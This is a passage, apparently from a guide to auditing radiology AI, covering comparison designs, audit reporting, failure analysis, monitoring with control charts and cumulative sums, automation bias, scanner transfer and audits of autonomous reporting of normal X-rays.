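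*How to study improvement interventions* warns against choosing comparison hospitals only for obvious similarities such as size or teaching status. For fracture software, it matters more who reads the X-rays at night and how soon a radiologist checks them.

A single hospital can sometimes find a comparison group among its own patients. *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE* (Petry, Lansky and colleagues, 2022) examined whether patients with brain haemorrhages or lung clots went home sooner after a Los Angeles hospital began using AI triage. One comparison group was patients with hip fractures, who faced the same pressure on beds but were not triaged by the software.

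Scans that the software calls negative are a poor comparison group for reporting times, because triage can delay them by moving other scans ahead. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, the average turnaround rose from 67 to 80 minutes for head scans with a haemorrhage and from 91 to 133 minutes for those without. Subtracting the first increase from the second suggests that the software saved 29 minutes, but the software could have caused part of the delay to negative scans.

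The same calculation can be applied to the Budapest figures, with the software's own score as the comparison. The radiologists gained 0.9 points and the software gained 5.7, a difference of −4.8 points for the radiologists (interval −9.8 to +0.1). This is not good evidence that access to AI made them worse, because the calculation assumes that whatever made February easier for the software made it equally easier for people, and there is no reason to expect that. The result does show that the published rise of 0.9 points is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

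### Introducing the software in stages

A group of hospitals can start using the software on different dates. Researchers can then compare each site before and after its own start date, and use the sites that haven't started yet to detect other changes over the same period. A lockdown or a severe winter affects every site at once, whereas the software's effect should appear at each site when that site starts using it. The stroke software trial in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* used this design and defined a transition period around each start date.

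*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) describes how the classical difference-in-differences method can give a biased answer when the effect varies between sites or over time. Suppose hospital A starts using the software a year before hospital B. When B starts, the classical method may use A as a comparison site, although A already has the software. If A's staff are still getting better at using it, the method treats their improvement as background change and subtracts it from B's. B's gain then looks too small, and may even look like a loss. A team can avoid this by comparing each new site only with sites that have not yet started. The last site to start then has no comparison site, so its later results add little.

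A single department can compare results with and without AI over the same period by switching the software on and off. At a children's emergency department in Leipzig, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, made fracture software available on alternate days for six months, so both groups of children were seen in the same seasons and by much the same doctors. Radiologists corrected the diagnosis the next day for 35 of 405 children without AI (8.6%) and 15 of 262 with it (5.7%). The ratio of the second rate to the first was 0.66, with an uncertainty interval from 0.37 to 1.19. This design is far better than a before-and-after comparison, but the study was too small to show whether AI reduced corrections. Server failures also made the software unavailable on about 16 days, and the researchers counted children seen on those days in the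 group without AI.

Alternating between periods with and without the software assumes that it has no lasting effect on the people who use it. A doctor who learns from the AI's marks may later spot a similar fracture unaided, which would make results with and without the software look more alike. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for this carry-over in the planned analysis of a randomised trial. The trial alternates the software by month at three groups of English hospitals and aims to include 45,000 patients.

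## Reporting the result, acting on it and repeating the audit

The department will use the audit report to decide whether to keep the software, and the next audit team will use it as a baseline. Both need enough detail to redo the calculations.

### What the report must state

| What to state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The software's name, version and threshold, and the scanners | Tell whether the result applies to the software now in use |
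| The dates of the scans and of the review | Look for changes in season, staff or equipment |
| The audit standard, target and statistical test, and when the team chose them | Confirm that nobody chose them to suit the result |
| How many scans were eligible, selected, rejected by the software, excluded and reviewed | Count rejected scans as misses, and spot partial verification |
| The full two-by-two table, or the discordant pairs in a paired comparison | Recalculate every measure |
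| Who decided what each scan showed, and whether they saw the software's output | Judge whether the reference standard favours the software |
| Confidence intervals | See which other results would fit the data |
| Who paid for the audit and who analysed it | Judge conflicts of interest |

Much of this also belongs in a published accuracy study. The usual guideline for such studies is STARD, but *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains that the 2015 version of STARD did not address the problems AI raises. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues therefore published a version for AI in September 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the added items make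 STARD-AI long, that it lacks detailed instructions for authors, and that it will help only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. STARD-AI covers accuracy studies, so an audit team also has to add its standard, its target and the action the department will take.

Complete reporting helps readers find mistakes in an audit, though it does not make the audit sound. For example, anyone can recalculate the sensitivity in the London lung clot evaluation because the paper gives the counts.

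Two British evaluations of software that identifies normal chest X-rays show why counts matter more than percentages. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study at University Hospital Birmingham that compared ChestLink, a product designed to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, with 82,761 clinical reports. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product, Annalise, silently on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS sites.

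| | Clinically significant misses | Share of X-rays the software called normal | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Birmingham | 15 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| Annalise, five sites | 31 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The published miss rates for ChestLink (0.15%) and Annalise (0.05%) use different denominators. ChestLink's is a share of the X-rays the software called normal, while Annalise's is a share of all X-rays. Annalise's rate was higher when both were calculated the same way, whichever denominator was used. Chance could easily explain the gap among X-rays called normal (p ≈ 0.12), but probably not the gap among all X-rays (p ≈ 0.001). The two teams may also have defined "clinically significant" differently.

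Even the Birmingham denominator is uncertain. The summary gives 9,821 as the number of X-rays that both ChestLink and the clinicians classified as normal, and adds 426 that only ChestLink classified as normal. ChestLink's total would then be 10,247, but the published percentages use 9,821. A two-by-two table would have made the correct denominator clear.

### Finding out why the software failed

A failure analysis looks for patterns in the errors. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure with five stages, adapted from a general method for auditing AI. Applied to software like ChestLink, it would run as follows:

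1. **Scoping.** The team states what the software is for, what it should achieve and which outcomes are unacceptable. One such outcome might be reporting an obvious lung cancer as normal.
2. **Mapping.** The team traces a scan's path from the scanner to the treatment decision and lists what could go wrong. It ranks each risk by how severe and how frequent the error would be, and how likely staff are to catch it. A miss would rank high here because no radiologist would look at the X-ray.
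3. **Artefact collection.** The team gathers the software's documentation, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data and the audit data. If a program labels the reports, its error rate belongs here too.
4. **Testing.** The team examines the errors one by one, compares groups of patients and scans, and tries the software on deliberately difficult cases.
5. **Reflection.** The team decides what to do, writes a summary and plans the next audit.

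The published Birmingham figures cover only part of the testing stage. Of 426 disagreements, 15 were important misses, but the figures don't show what those 15 had in common. By contrast, Storey and colleagues report that most of the findings Annalise missed were subtle or overlapped other structures.

They also found 412 disagreements caused by the program that labelled the reports. The published percentages imply that the software classified as normal about 750 X-rays that were labelled abnormal. If all 412 errors were among these, more than half of the software's apparent misses were labelling mistakes. A team that sent the whole list to the supplier would have wasted much of the supplier's time.

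After finding a pattern among the errors, auditors still need to work out the error rate for that type of case. In an audit of hip fracture software that Liu and colleagues use as their example, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The auditors then identified every such hip in the sample, including those the software had read correctly. The error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall. Medica's list of errors did not include an error rate for blurred scans.

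A team can use the risk scores to decide which problem to investigate first. The scores are subjective, however, and Liu and colleagues warn against using them as a measure of safety.

### Choosing what to do

The right action depends on the cause of the errors.

| What the team finds | Possible action | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept false marks or dismiss correct ones | Retrain readers on real examples | New staff need the training too |
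| Too many false alarms on all kinds of scan | Raise the threshold | The software will miss more disease |
| Errors concentrated in one group | Exclude the group or add a human check | Staff must be able to identify the group in advance |
| Repeated misses of one type of disease | Ask the supplier to retrain the software | The new version may need regulatory approval and will need its own audit |
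| Serious harm, or an unexplained fall in performance | Suspend the software | Staff must take back the work at short notice |

Excluding a group can also be unfair if its members then get slower or poorer care. In the hip fracture audit, the proposed response was to keep monitoring patients with deformed hips and to exclude them if further cases confirmed the problem.

Sometimes the best solution is to leave the software unchanged. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI triage tool did not prioritise a child's head CT because it was not approved for children. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it, and the report was delayed by several hours. The hospital kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head CT to the top of the reporting list.

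Liu and colleagues also recommend considering a hard stop threshold, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the software. Agreeing on it in advance avoids an argument when something has gone wrong. However, if the samples are small, performance will often fall below the threshold by chance. Suppose software finds 90% of diseased scans in the long run, the hospital checks ten diseased scans a month, and the hard stop is 80%. The software has a 7% chance of finding seven or fewer in a given month, and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

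### Who needs to know

The supplier needs the software version, the threshold and examples of the errors, with patients' identities removed. The department should ask whether other hospitals have reported the same problem and whether the supplier will retest the product after changing it.

Departments also report incidents through the hospital's own system and to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. The college defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. Departments still have to decide how this applies to a miss that the radiologist caught. Liu and colleagues advise reporting near misses because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

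The college recommends discussing AI errors at radiology events and learning meetings, where staff already review mistakes in reporting. It also keeps a register of AI products in use, which a department can use to find other hospitals with the same software and share its findings with them.

### When disagreement rises from 3% to 8%

In the college's example of a pneumothorax audit, the AI and the radiologists disagree on 3% of cases in one cycle and 8% in the next. The college suggests that the department review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. A chi-square test of the change would also need the number of cases, which the example does not give.

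| Scans per cycle | Disagreements | Rise, with 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, then 8 | 5 points (−1.3 to 11.3) | 0.12 |
| 200 | 6, then 16 | 5 points (0.6 to 9.4) | 0.03 |

The department should review the eight X-rays whether or not the increase is statistically significant, because the review takes little time and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. If the true rate had risen from 3% to 8%, an audit with 100 scans per cycle would have only about a one in three chance of a significant result, so a department that waited for significance would usually miss a real problem. The audit would need about 320 scans per cycle for an 80% chance.

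The review also shows whether the software or the radiologists were wrong. The eight cases might be pneumothoraces that the software missed, false alarms by the software, or pneumothoraces that the software found and the radiologists missed. If the radiologists missed them, the software is working correctly and the radiologists may need training.

A single serious miss justifies a review, whatever the overall miss rate. The department needs stronger evidence before concluding that the software has become less accurate or replacing it.

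### Repeated checks and false alarms

A department that tests for a change every month will eventually find one by chance, just as it would by testing many subgroups. With 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

A control chart reduces false alarms by setting wider limits. The team plots each month's rate against a baseline and investigates if it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations away:

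limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline rate and n is the number of scans per month. With a baseline of 3% and 100 scans a month, the upper limit is 8.1%, so a month with eight disagreements would fall just inside it. The chance of a false alarm above this limit is about 4% a year, but the limit also makes the chart slower to detect a real increase. If the true rate jumped to 8%, the chart would have a 41% chance of detecting the change in any one month and would take two or three months on average to do so.

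A control chart of this kind treats each month separately, so it can miss a small but lasting rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) combines evidence across months. Each month, the team adds the new disagreements to a running total and subtracts an allowance set between the acceptable and worrying levels. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. The invented example here uses 100 scans a month and an allowance of five disagreements.

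| Month | Disagreements | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | +2 | 6 |

No month comes close to the control chart's limit, but the total keeps rising. If the team investigates once the total reaches six, the investigation will start in month five. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% a year.

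### The FAMOS study

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested an automated system that uses cumulative sums. Some of them worked for Newton's Tree, which makes the system. It processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from two NHS trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other.

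FAMOS looks for unusual images, changes in how often the software reports each finding, and changes in how often readers agree with the software. It does not check whether the software is right. This makes constant monitoring practical, but a person still needs to investigate each warning.

The system flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and most of them had real problems such as poor positioning. The number means little, because the researchers set the cut-off close to the level that 10% of the images exceed, so the method would flag nearly a tenth of them even if all were good.

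For each finding, the system calculated how often the software should report it, given the patients' age and sex. It then kept two cumulative sum charts, one to detect a doubling of the odds and one to detect a halving. Four findings produced a warning, including an enlarged or "unfolded" aorta that one product reported less often than expected. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the two products covered 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts and about four expected false alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the warnings may be false.

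At each trust, four readers accepted or rejected the software's output on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level among the experienced radiographers at one trust. Among the senior trainee radiologists at the other, it rose from about 70% to a little over 80% (p = 0.020), though no individual reader's cumulative sum crossed its limits. The paper's abstract suggests that the rise shows growing automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The trainees may instead have learned when the software was right, a possibility raised in the body of the paper. A reference standard would have helped distinguish these explanations.

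The platform deleted the second trust's data on images and software output after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A department should keep its monitoring data at least until it has finished the next audit.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 algorithms that it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images instead of detecting disease. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe automatic daily alerts for technical failures, weekly charts of use and a yearly review of each algorithm.

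Simple counts revealed some of the most serious problems. Weekly runs fell to zero for two algorithms. One no longer received images from an MRI series because staff had changed the series description. A change in the computer systems had cut off the other, a prostate algorithm, which the clinic retired because a suitable alternative was already in use.

An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck also kept failing, and each failure that staff reported seemed to have a different cause. The team didn't see a pattern until the yearly review, when it looked at the failures together and traced many of them to the large images and thin slices produced by new CT scanners. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare the images when the algorithm failed, compared with 19 minutes when it worked. The clinic stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner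 than 0.5 mm, and began developing a replacement.

These checks show whether an algorithm is running and in use, but not whether its output is correct. The clinic has an advantage over most hospitals because it can modify its own algorithms without waiting for a supplier.

### What radiologists say about monitoring

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still being tested. The most common method was to compare the software's results with radiologists' reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using a language program for the comparison. The researchers chose people with experience of or interest in AI, so monitoring was probably even less common among other radiologists.

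The main obstacle was time. One radiologist had done the work unpaid. Others doubted the value of buttons that let readers agree or disagree with the software, because busy people click them inconsistently and mostly when something is wrong. This can greatly inflate the apparent error rate. If the software is wrong on 5% of scans, and readers record 80% of its errors but only 20% of its correct results, errors will make up 17% of the records.

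Several interviewees recommended giving a named person paid time for the work and starting with simple manual checks. One said that reporting problems to suppliers was difficult without an agreed definition of an AI adverse event.

### When to audit again

According to Chow and colleagues, the joint statement by radiology societies recommends a re-evaluation at least once a year. The college advises checking more often where errors could do more harm, and being particularly vigilant after a change to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software. A department should also re-audit after acting on a poor result, once enough new scans have accumulated.

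The new audit should use fresh scans but keep the same standard, definitions and method of establishing the truth. If the first audit used one unblinded reader and the second uses a blinded panel, the measured sensitivity may fall even though the software has not changed. A team that wants to improve its method can also reassess a sample of the old scans with the new method, to see how much of the difference in results comes from the change in method.

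## What a retrospective audit cannot establish

A retrospective audit cannot establish whether patients are better off because of the software, even if a department repeats the audit every year and passes each time. The patients in the audit have already had their care, so it cannot show what happens when a radiologist accepts or dismisses a mark made by the software and a doctor acts on the report.

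### Whether patients do better

Finding more disease helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Detecting one is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead to surgery that has no benefit. Doctors can't tell which individual cancers are harmless, so an audit counts every one as a correct call. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an estimate, based on more than 57,000 women, that 3.7% of cancers found at screening in the NHS programme are overdiagnosed. The share may be different among the extra cancers that AI finds.

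*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The trial followed the women after screening, and its main measure was the rate of interval cancers over the next two years.

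| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises that analysis.

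The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it overstates the known benefit. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and the published rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from extra cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Some of the women with these cancers probably benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

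Interval cancers are a better guide to benefit because they usually come to light through symptoms, regardless of who read the mammogram. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41). The trial's non-inferiority margin was 20% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though the trial reports these differences only descriptively.

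Even this trial leaves the main question open because, as Sánchez points out, none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial found 68 in situ cancers (those that have not spread from where they started) with AI and 45 without. In a comment on the interim results, reported by Springer Medicine, Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti said it was important to find out whether the extra in situ cancers reflected overdiagnosis.

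Chance decided which women had AI-supported screening, so the two groups should have been alike in age, breast density and unrecorded risk factors. The same programme screened both groups over the same months, which removes the seasonal and staffing changes that distort a before-and-after comparison. When AI-supported reading led to a recall, the woman also had tests and, if necessary, treatment, whereas in an audit of old mammograms, a woman whom only the software flagged had not been recalled.

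An audit with long follow-up can establish more. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's software flagged interval cancers, which suggests that some women could have been treated sooner, but this can't show how many would have had better outcomes.

### The SAMURAI-fracture trial

For fractures, the consequences of an error appear within weeks, so a trial can measure them sooner. Novak and colleagues published the protocol for SAMURAI-fracture in August 2026, after recruitment had begun that January. The trial covers emergency departments and minor injury units at four NHS trusts. Its three groups of sites use the RBfracture software in alternate months for six months, and each group is randomly assigned to start with it on or off.

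The main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary healthcare contact. A patient with a missed fracture may need a phone call or a second visit, and a patient wrongly told of a fracture may attend a fracture clinic unnecessarily. An audit could show that the software would have marked the missed fracture, but not that the emergency doctor would have believed the mark or that the patient would have avoided the second visit.

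The researchers hope to detect a fall in unnecessary contacts from 5.5% to 4.0% of patients. By the formula used earlier for the Milan recalls, this would take about 6,300 patients in total if their outcomes were independent. The target of 45,000 leaves a wide margin for similarities between patients who share a hospital's staff and referral habits. Randomising only three groups can't ensure that the hospitals are balanced, so the trial relies mostly on comparing each group with itself in neighbouring months.

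In the trial, as in the Milan study, the radiologists and radiographers who check the emergency doctors' diagnoses can see the software's output, and no separate panel settles disagreements. This weakness is more likely to distort the number of recalls than the number of patients who return on their own because of continuing pain.

### How readers respond to the software

Radiologists wrote the original reports on past scans without the software, so an audit of those scans can't show how the software's marks would have affected their judgement. Automation bias can lead a radiologist to accept a false mark or to overlook disease that the software left unmarked.

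Two recent experiments tested both possibilities. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten NHS breast screening readers to assess 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Both teams deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong.

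| Experiment | Software's error | Readers | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Missed a cancer | Breast screening readers | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | Marked a breast without cancer | Breast screening readers | 21% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues | Marked a normal artery | Under a year in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | Marked a normal artery | Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
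| Kim and colleagues | Marked a normal artery | Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

The breast screening figures are medians. For the brain scans, "right" means that the reader rated an aneurysm as certainly absent.

The breast screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet when reading with AI they found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled slightly less often on those mammograms. But the reading with AI always came second. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by then, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong, which makes this shift less likely to be the full explanation.

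Kim and colleagues gave each radiologist AI for half of the scans in each session, so that reading order would not bias the comparison. The least experienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings when they saw the AI's marks and 9 of 30 when they did not. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. AI also raised the least experienced group's sensitivity from 69% to 100%. This gain is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers chose most of the scans with aneurysms from those the software had marked correctly.

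Neither experiment measures how much harm automation bias does in ordinary work. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a department would tolerate. If it missed 10% of cancers in practice, a fall in readers' sensitivity from 71% to 39% on those cancers would lower their overall sensitivity by 3.2 percentage points. A four-point gain from AI on the other 90% would more than offset that loss.

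*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives figures at a more realistic error rate. Eight pathologists assessed the same tissue samples with and without AI, and the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 81 of those 120, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, so the software could have misled them in at most 39. In 12 of those 39, nearly a third, the pathologist changed a right answer to the software's wrong one. This harm occurred in only 0.2% of all assisted readings, mainly because the software was rarely wrong.

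Readers do resist software in some settings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of 220 women's mammograms, some by AI and some by other radiologists. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI. They also dismissed 13 of the software's correct marks and apparently none of the human first readers'. Some of the software's errors may have been easier to spot, since the radiologists rejected 63% of its marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The final decisions were still less accurate when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms than the human first readers. In the children's fracture study by Pauling and colleagues, a majority of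 the radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases and was right in 76 of them.

Researchers who read past scans at leisure also will not reproduce the time pressure that increased reliance on AI in the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Recording only the reader's diagnosis can hide AI's effect on patient management. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainees who had put a breast image in the correct category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

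Readers' performance may also change over months. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres adopted it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The comparison covered only three months on either side of adoption and had no control group, so other changes could explain the fall.

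A department can rely less on predictions about how readers will respond to the software by choosing when they see its output. In the Aberdeen service studied by de Vries and colleagues, the first readers, who made the routine decision, never saw the output. Only the senior readers who did the extra review saw the software's marks. The absence of marks could not make the first readers less careful, so a retrospective audit is a better guide to this arrangement than to concurrent reading.

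Once the software is live, an audit can also look for automation bias directly, by checking whether radiologists now catch fewer of the cases that the software misses. Detecting a fall as large as the one in the breast screening experiment would require about 34 software misses in each period. Medica's auditors found 16 misses in 1,315 head scans, so a similar department would need to re-read about 2,800 scans from before the software went live and 2,800 from after. Detecting a fall half as large would require more than 11,000 scans from each period.

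### Whether a pass holds on another scanner

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* shows that an audit result may stop applying after even a small change. Researchers ran a product called Mia on past mammograms from NHS Grampian's breast screening service in Scotland. The manufacturer had supplied a threshold, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the service's model of mammography machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

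| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 found by routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Software, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Software, recalibrated thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |
| Existing service, after double reading | 5.0% | 303, by definition |

The manufacturer needed more than 16,000 of the service's own mammograms to recalibrate the software. On the remaining 45,444, recalibration avoided about 16,000 recalls but caused the software to miss 21 cancers that routine screening had found. The recalibrated software still recalled more than twice as many women as the first human reader did. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the table does not include.

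During the study, staff upgraded the software on four of the five machines from version 1.7 to 1.8. At the first recalibrated threshold, the AI's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% on images from the old version and 24% to 39% on images from the new one. The AI had not changed, and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. The manufacturer had to set a separate threshold for each version. The Royal College of Radiologists' example of an upgrade that tripled the recall rate to nearly half of all studies seems to combine two results from this study. The rate of nearly half occurred at the preset threshold, and the tripling occurred after the first recalibration.

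Google's software had a similar problem with the same model of machine. Kelly and colleagues found that it recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic model. In their later trial on live scans, recall rates varied widely from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to notice.

A department can't rely on a result from a different product either, even one sold for the same purpose. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a study led by Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield that compared seven products on chest X-rays of the same 5,235 patients, 72 of whom had a lung cancer visible on the X-ray.

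| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| False positives beyond those in the radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

All seven products had a CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe. Based on 72 cancers, the lowest sensitivity is compatible with a true value of about 13% to 32%, and the highest with about 67% to 86%, so chance can't explain the gap. Different thresholds may explain part of it. The X-rays came from one centre and one radiography system, so the products might rank differently elsewhere.

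To address poor transfer, the team should run another local audit before the software goes live and after each relevant change. It should report results separately for each scanner model and software version. If the Scottish researchers had combined all the months, the average recall rate would not have been accurate for either version of the machine's software.

### Disease that everyone missed

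Re-reading scans can uncover one person's mistake but may miss one that every reader makes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three products and two radiologists on 3,902 head scans. All five called 3,517 of the scans clear, and the researchers did not check those further. Among the other 385, they confirmed 176 brain haemorrhages, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one product had flagged.

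Those eight show that two radiologists can miss the same haemorrhage, and there may have been others that the products missed too. A random check of the unanimous negatives would help, but considerable doubt would remain. If a panel re-read 300 of them and found no haemorrhages, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or about 35 haemorrhages in the full group, which would reduce an apparently perfect sensitivity to 83%.

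The problem is worse when the software learned from the same kind of labels that the audit treats as the truth. If radiologists tend to miss a faint type of fracture and a manufacturer trains its software on their reports, the software may learn to miss it too. An audit against similar reports would then count those misses as correct.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the choice of labels can affect measured accuracy. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI trained on the labels of a public image collection. Scored against those labels, the students were 60.4% accurate without AI and 65.3% accurate with it (p = 0.002). A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays and could not classify 23 of them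 as clearly healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% without AI to 80.8% with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.18).

This is only modest evidence that shared errors had inflated the benefit. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.23 by the first standard and 1.16 by the second, so the smaller number of images may explain much of the loss of statistical significance. The panel members also often disagreed. But the panel found disease in five of the 25 knees that were labelled healthy in the collection, and a student who spotted it in one of them would have been marked wrong under the original labels. An audit team can guard against shared errors by finding out how the manufacturer labelled its training images and using a different source of truth, such as later CT scans or cancer registrations.

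### When no radiologist reads the scan

Radiologists now report every chest X-ray, so a department can compare their reports with the software's output and investigate the differences. If software reported "normal" X-rays by itself, there would be no radiologist's report to compare with its output. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that ordinary discrepancy audits would then no longer be available.

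UK rules still forbid autonomous reporting, but Nash and colleagues explain that a shortage of radiologists and a backlog of unreported X-rays have made it attractive. Oxipit already has a European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Studies using thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting have achieved sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities between 28% and 67%, so radiologists would still have to read many healthy X-rays. There is also no agreed definition of "normal", and an X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with lung disease may be worrying for a young adult.

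Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. They consider incident reports insufficient on their own, because staff report few problems with medical devices. Reading a random sample would make it possible to estimate the miss rate again, though the sample would have to be large.

Suppose software reports 10,000 X-rays a year as normal and misses something important on 0.25% of them, or 25 a year. This was the rate in the five-site evaluation of Annalise. If radiologists re-read 500 of the X-rays, there is a 29% chance they would find none of the misses. Finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of 0.6%, or 60 missed findings a year. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate had doubled to 0.5%, they would need to re-read about 4,000 X-rays, which would use up much of the time the software was meant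 to save.

Hospitals that use the same version of the software could combine their samples, as long as they also checked each site's results for problems. They could also search for patients who had a cancer diagnosis or an abnormal CT in the months after a "normal" report. This would be cheaper than re-reading and would find some disease that a second reader would also miss, but the results would come later.

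Mixing the sample into ordinary reporting lists would keep the re-reading radiologists blinded. Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists some of these X-rays partly because people who see only abnormal scans may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn it.

### What audits can do that trials rarely do

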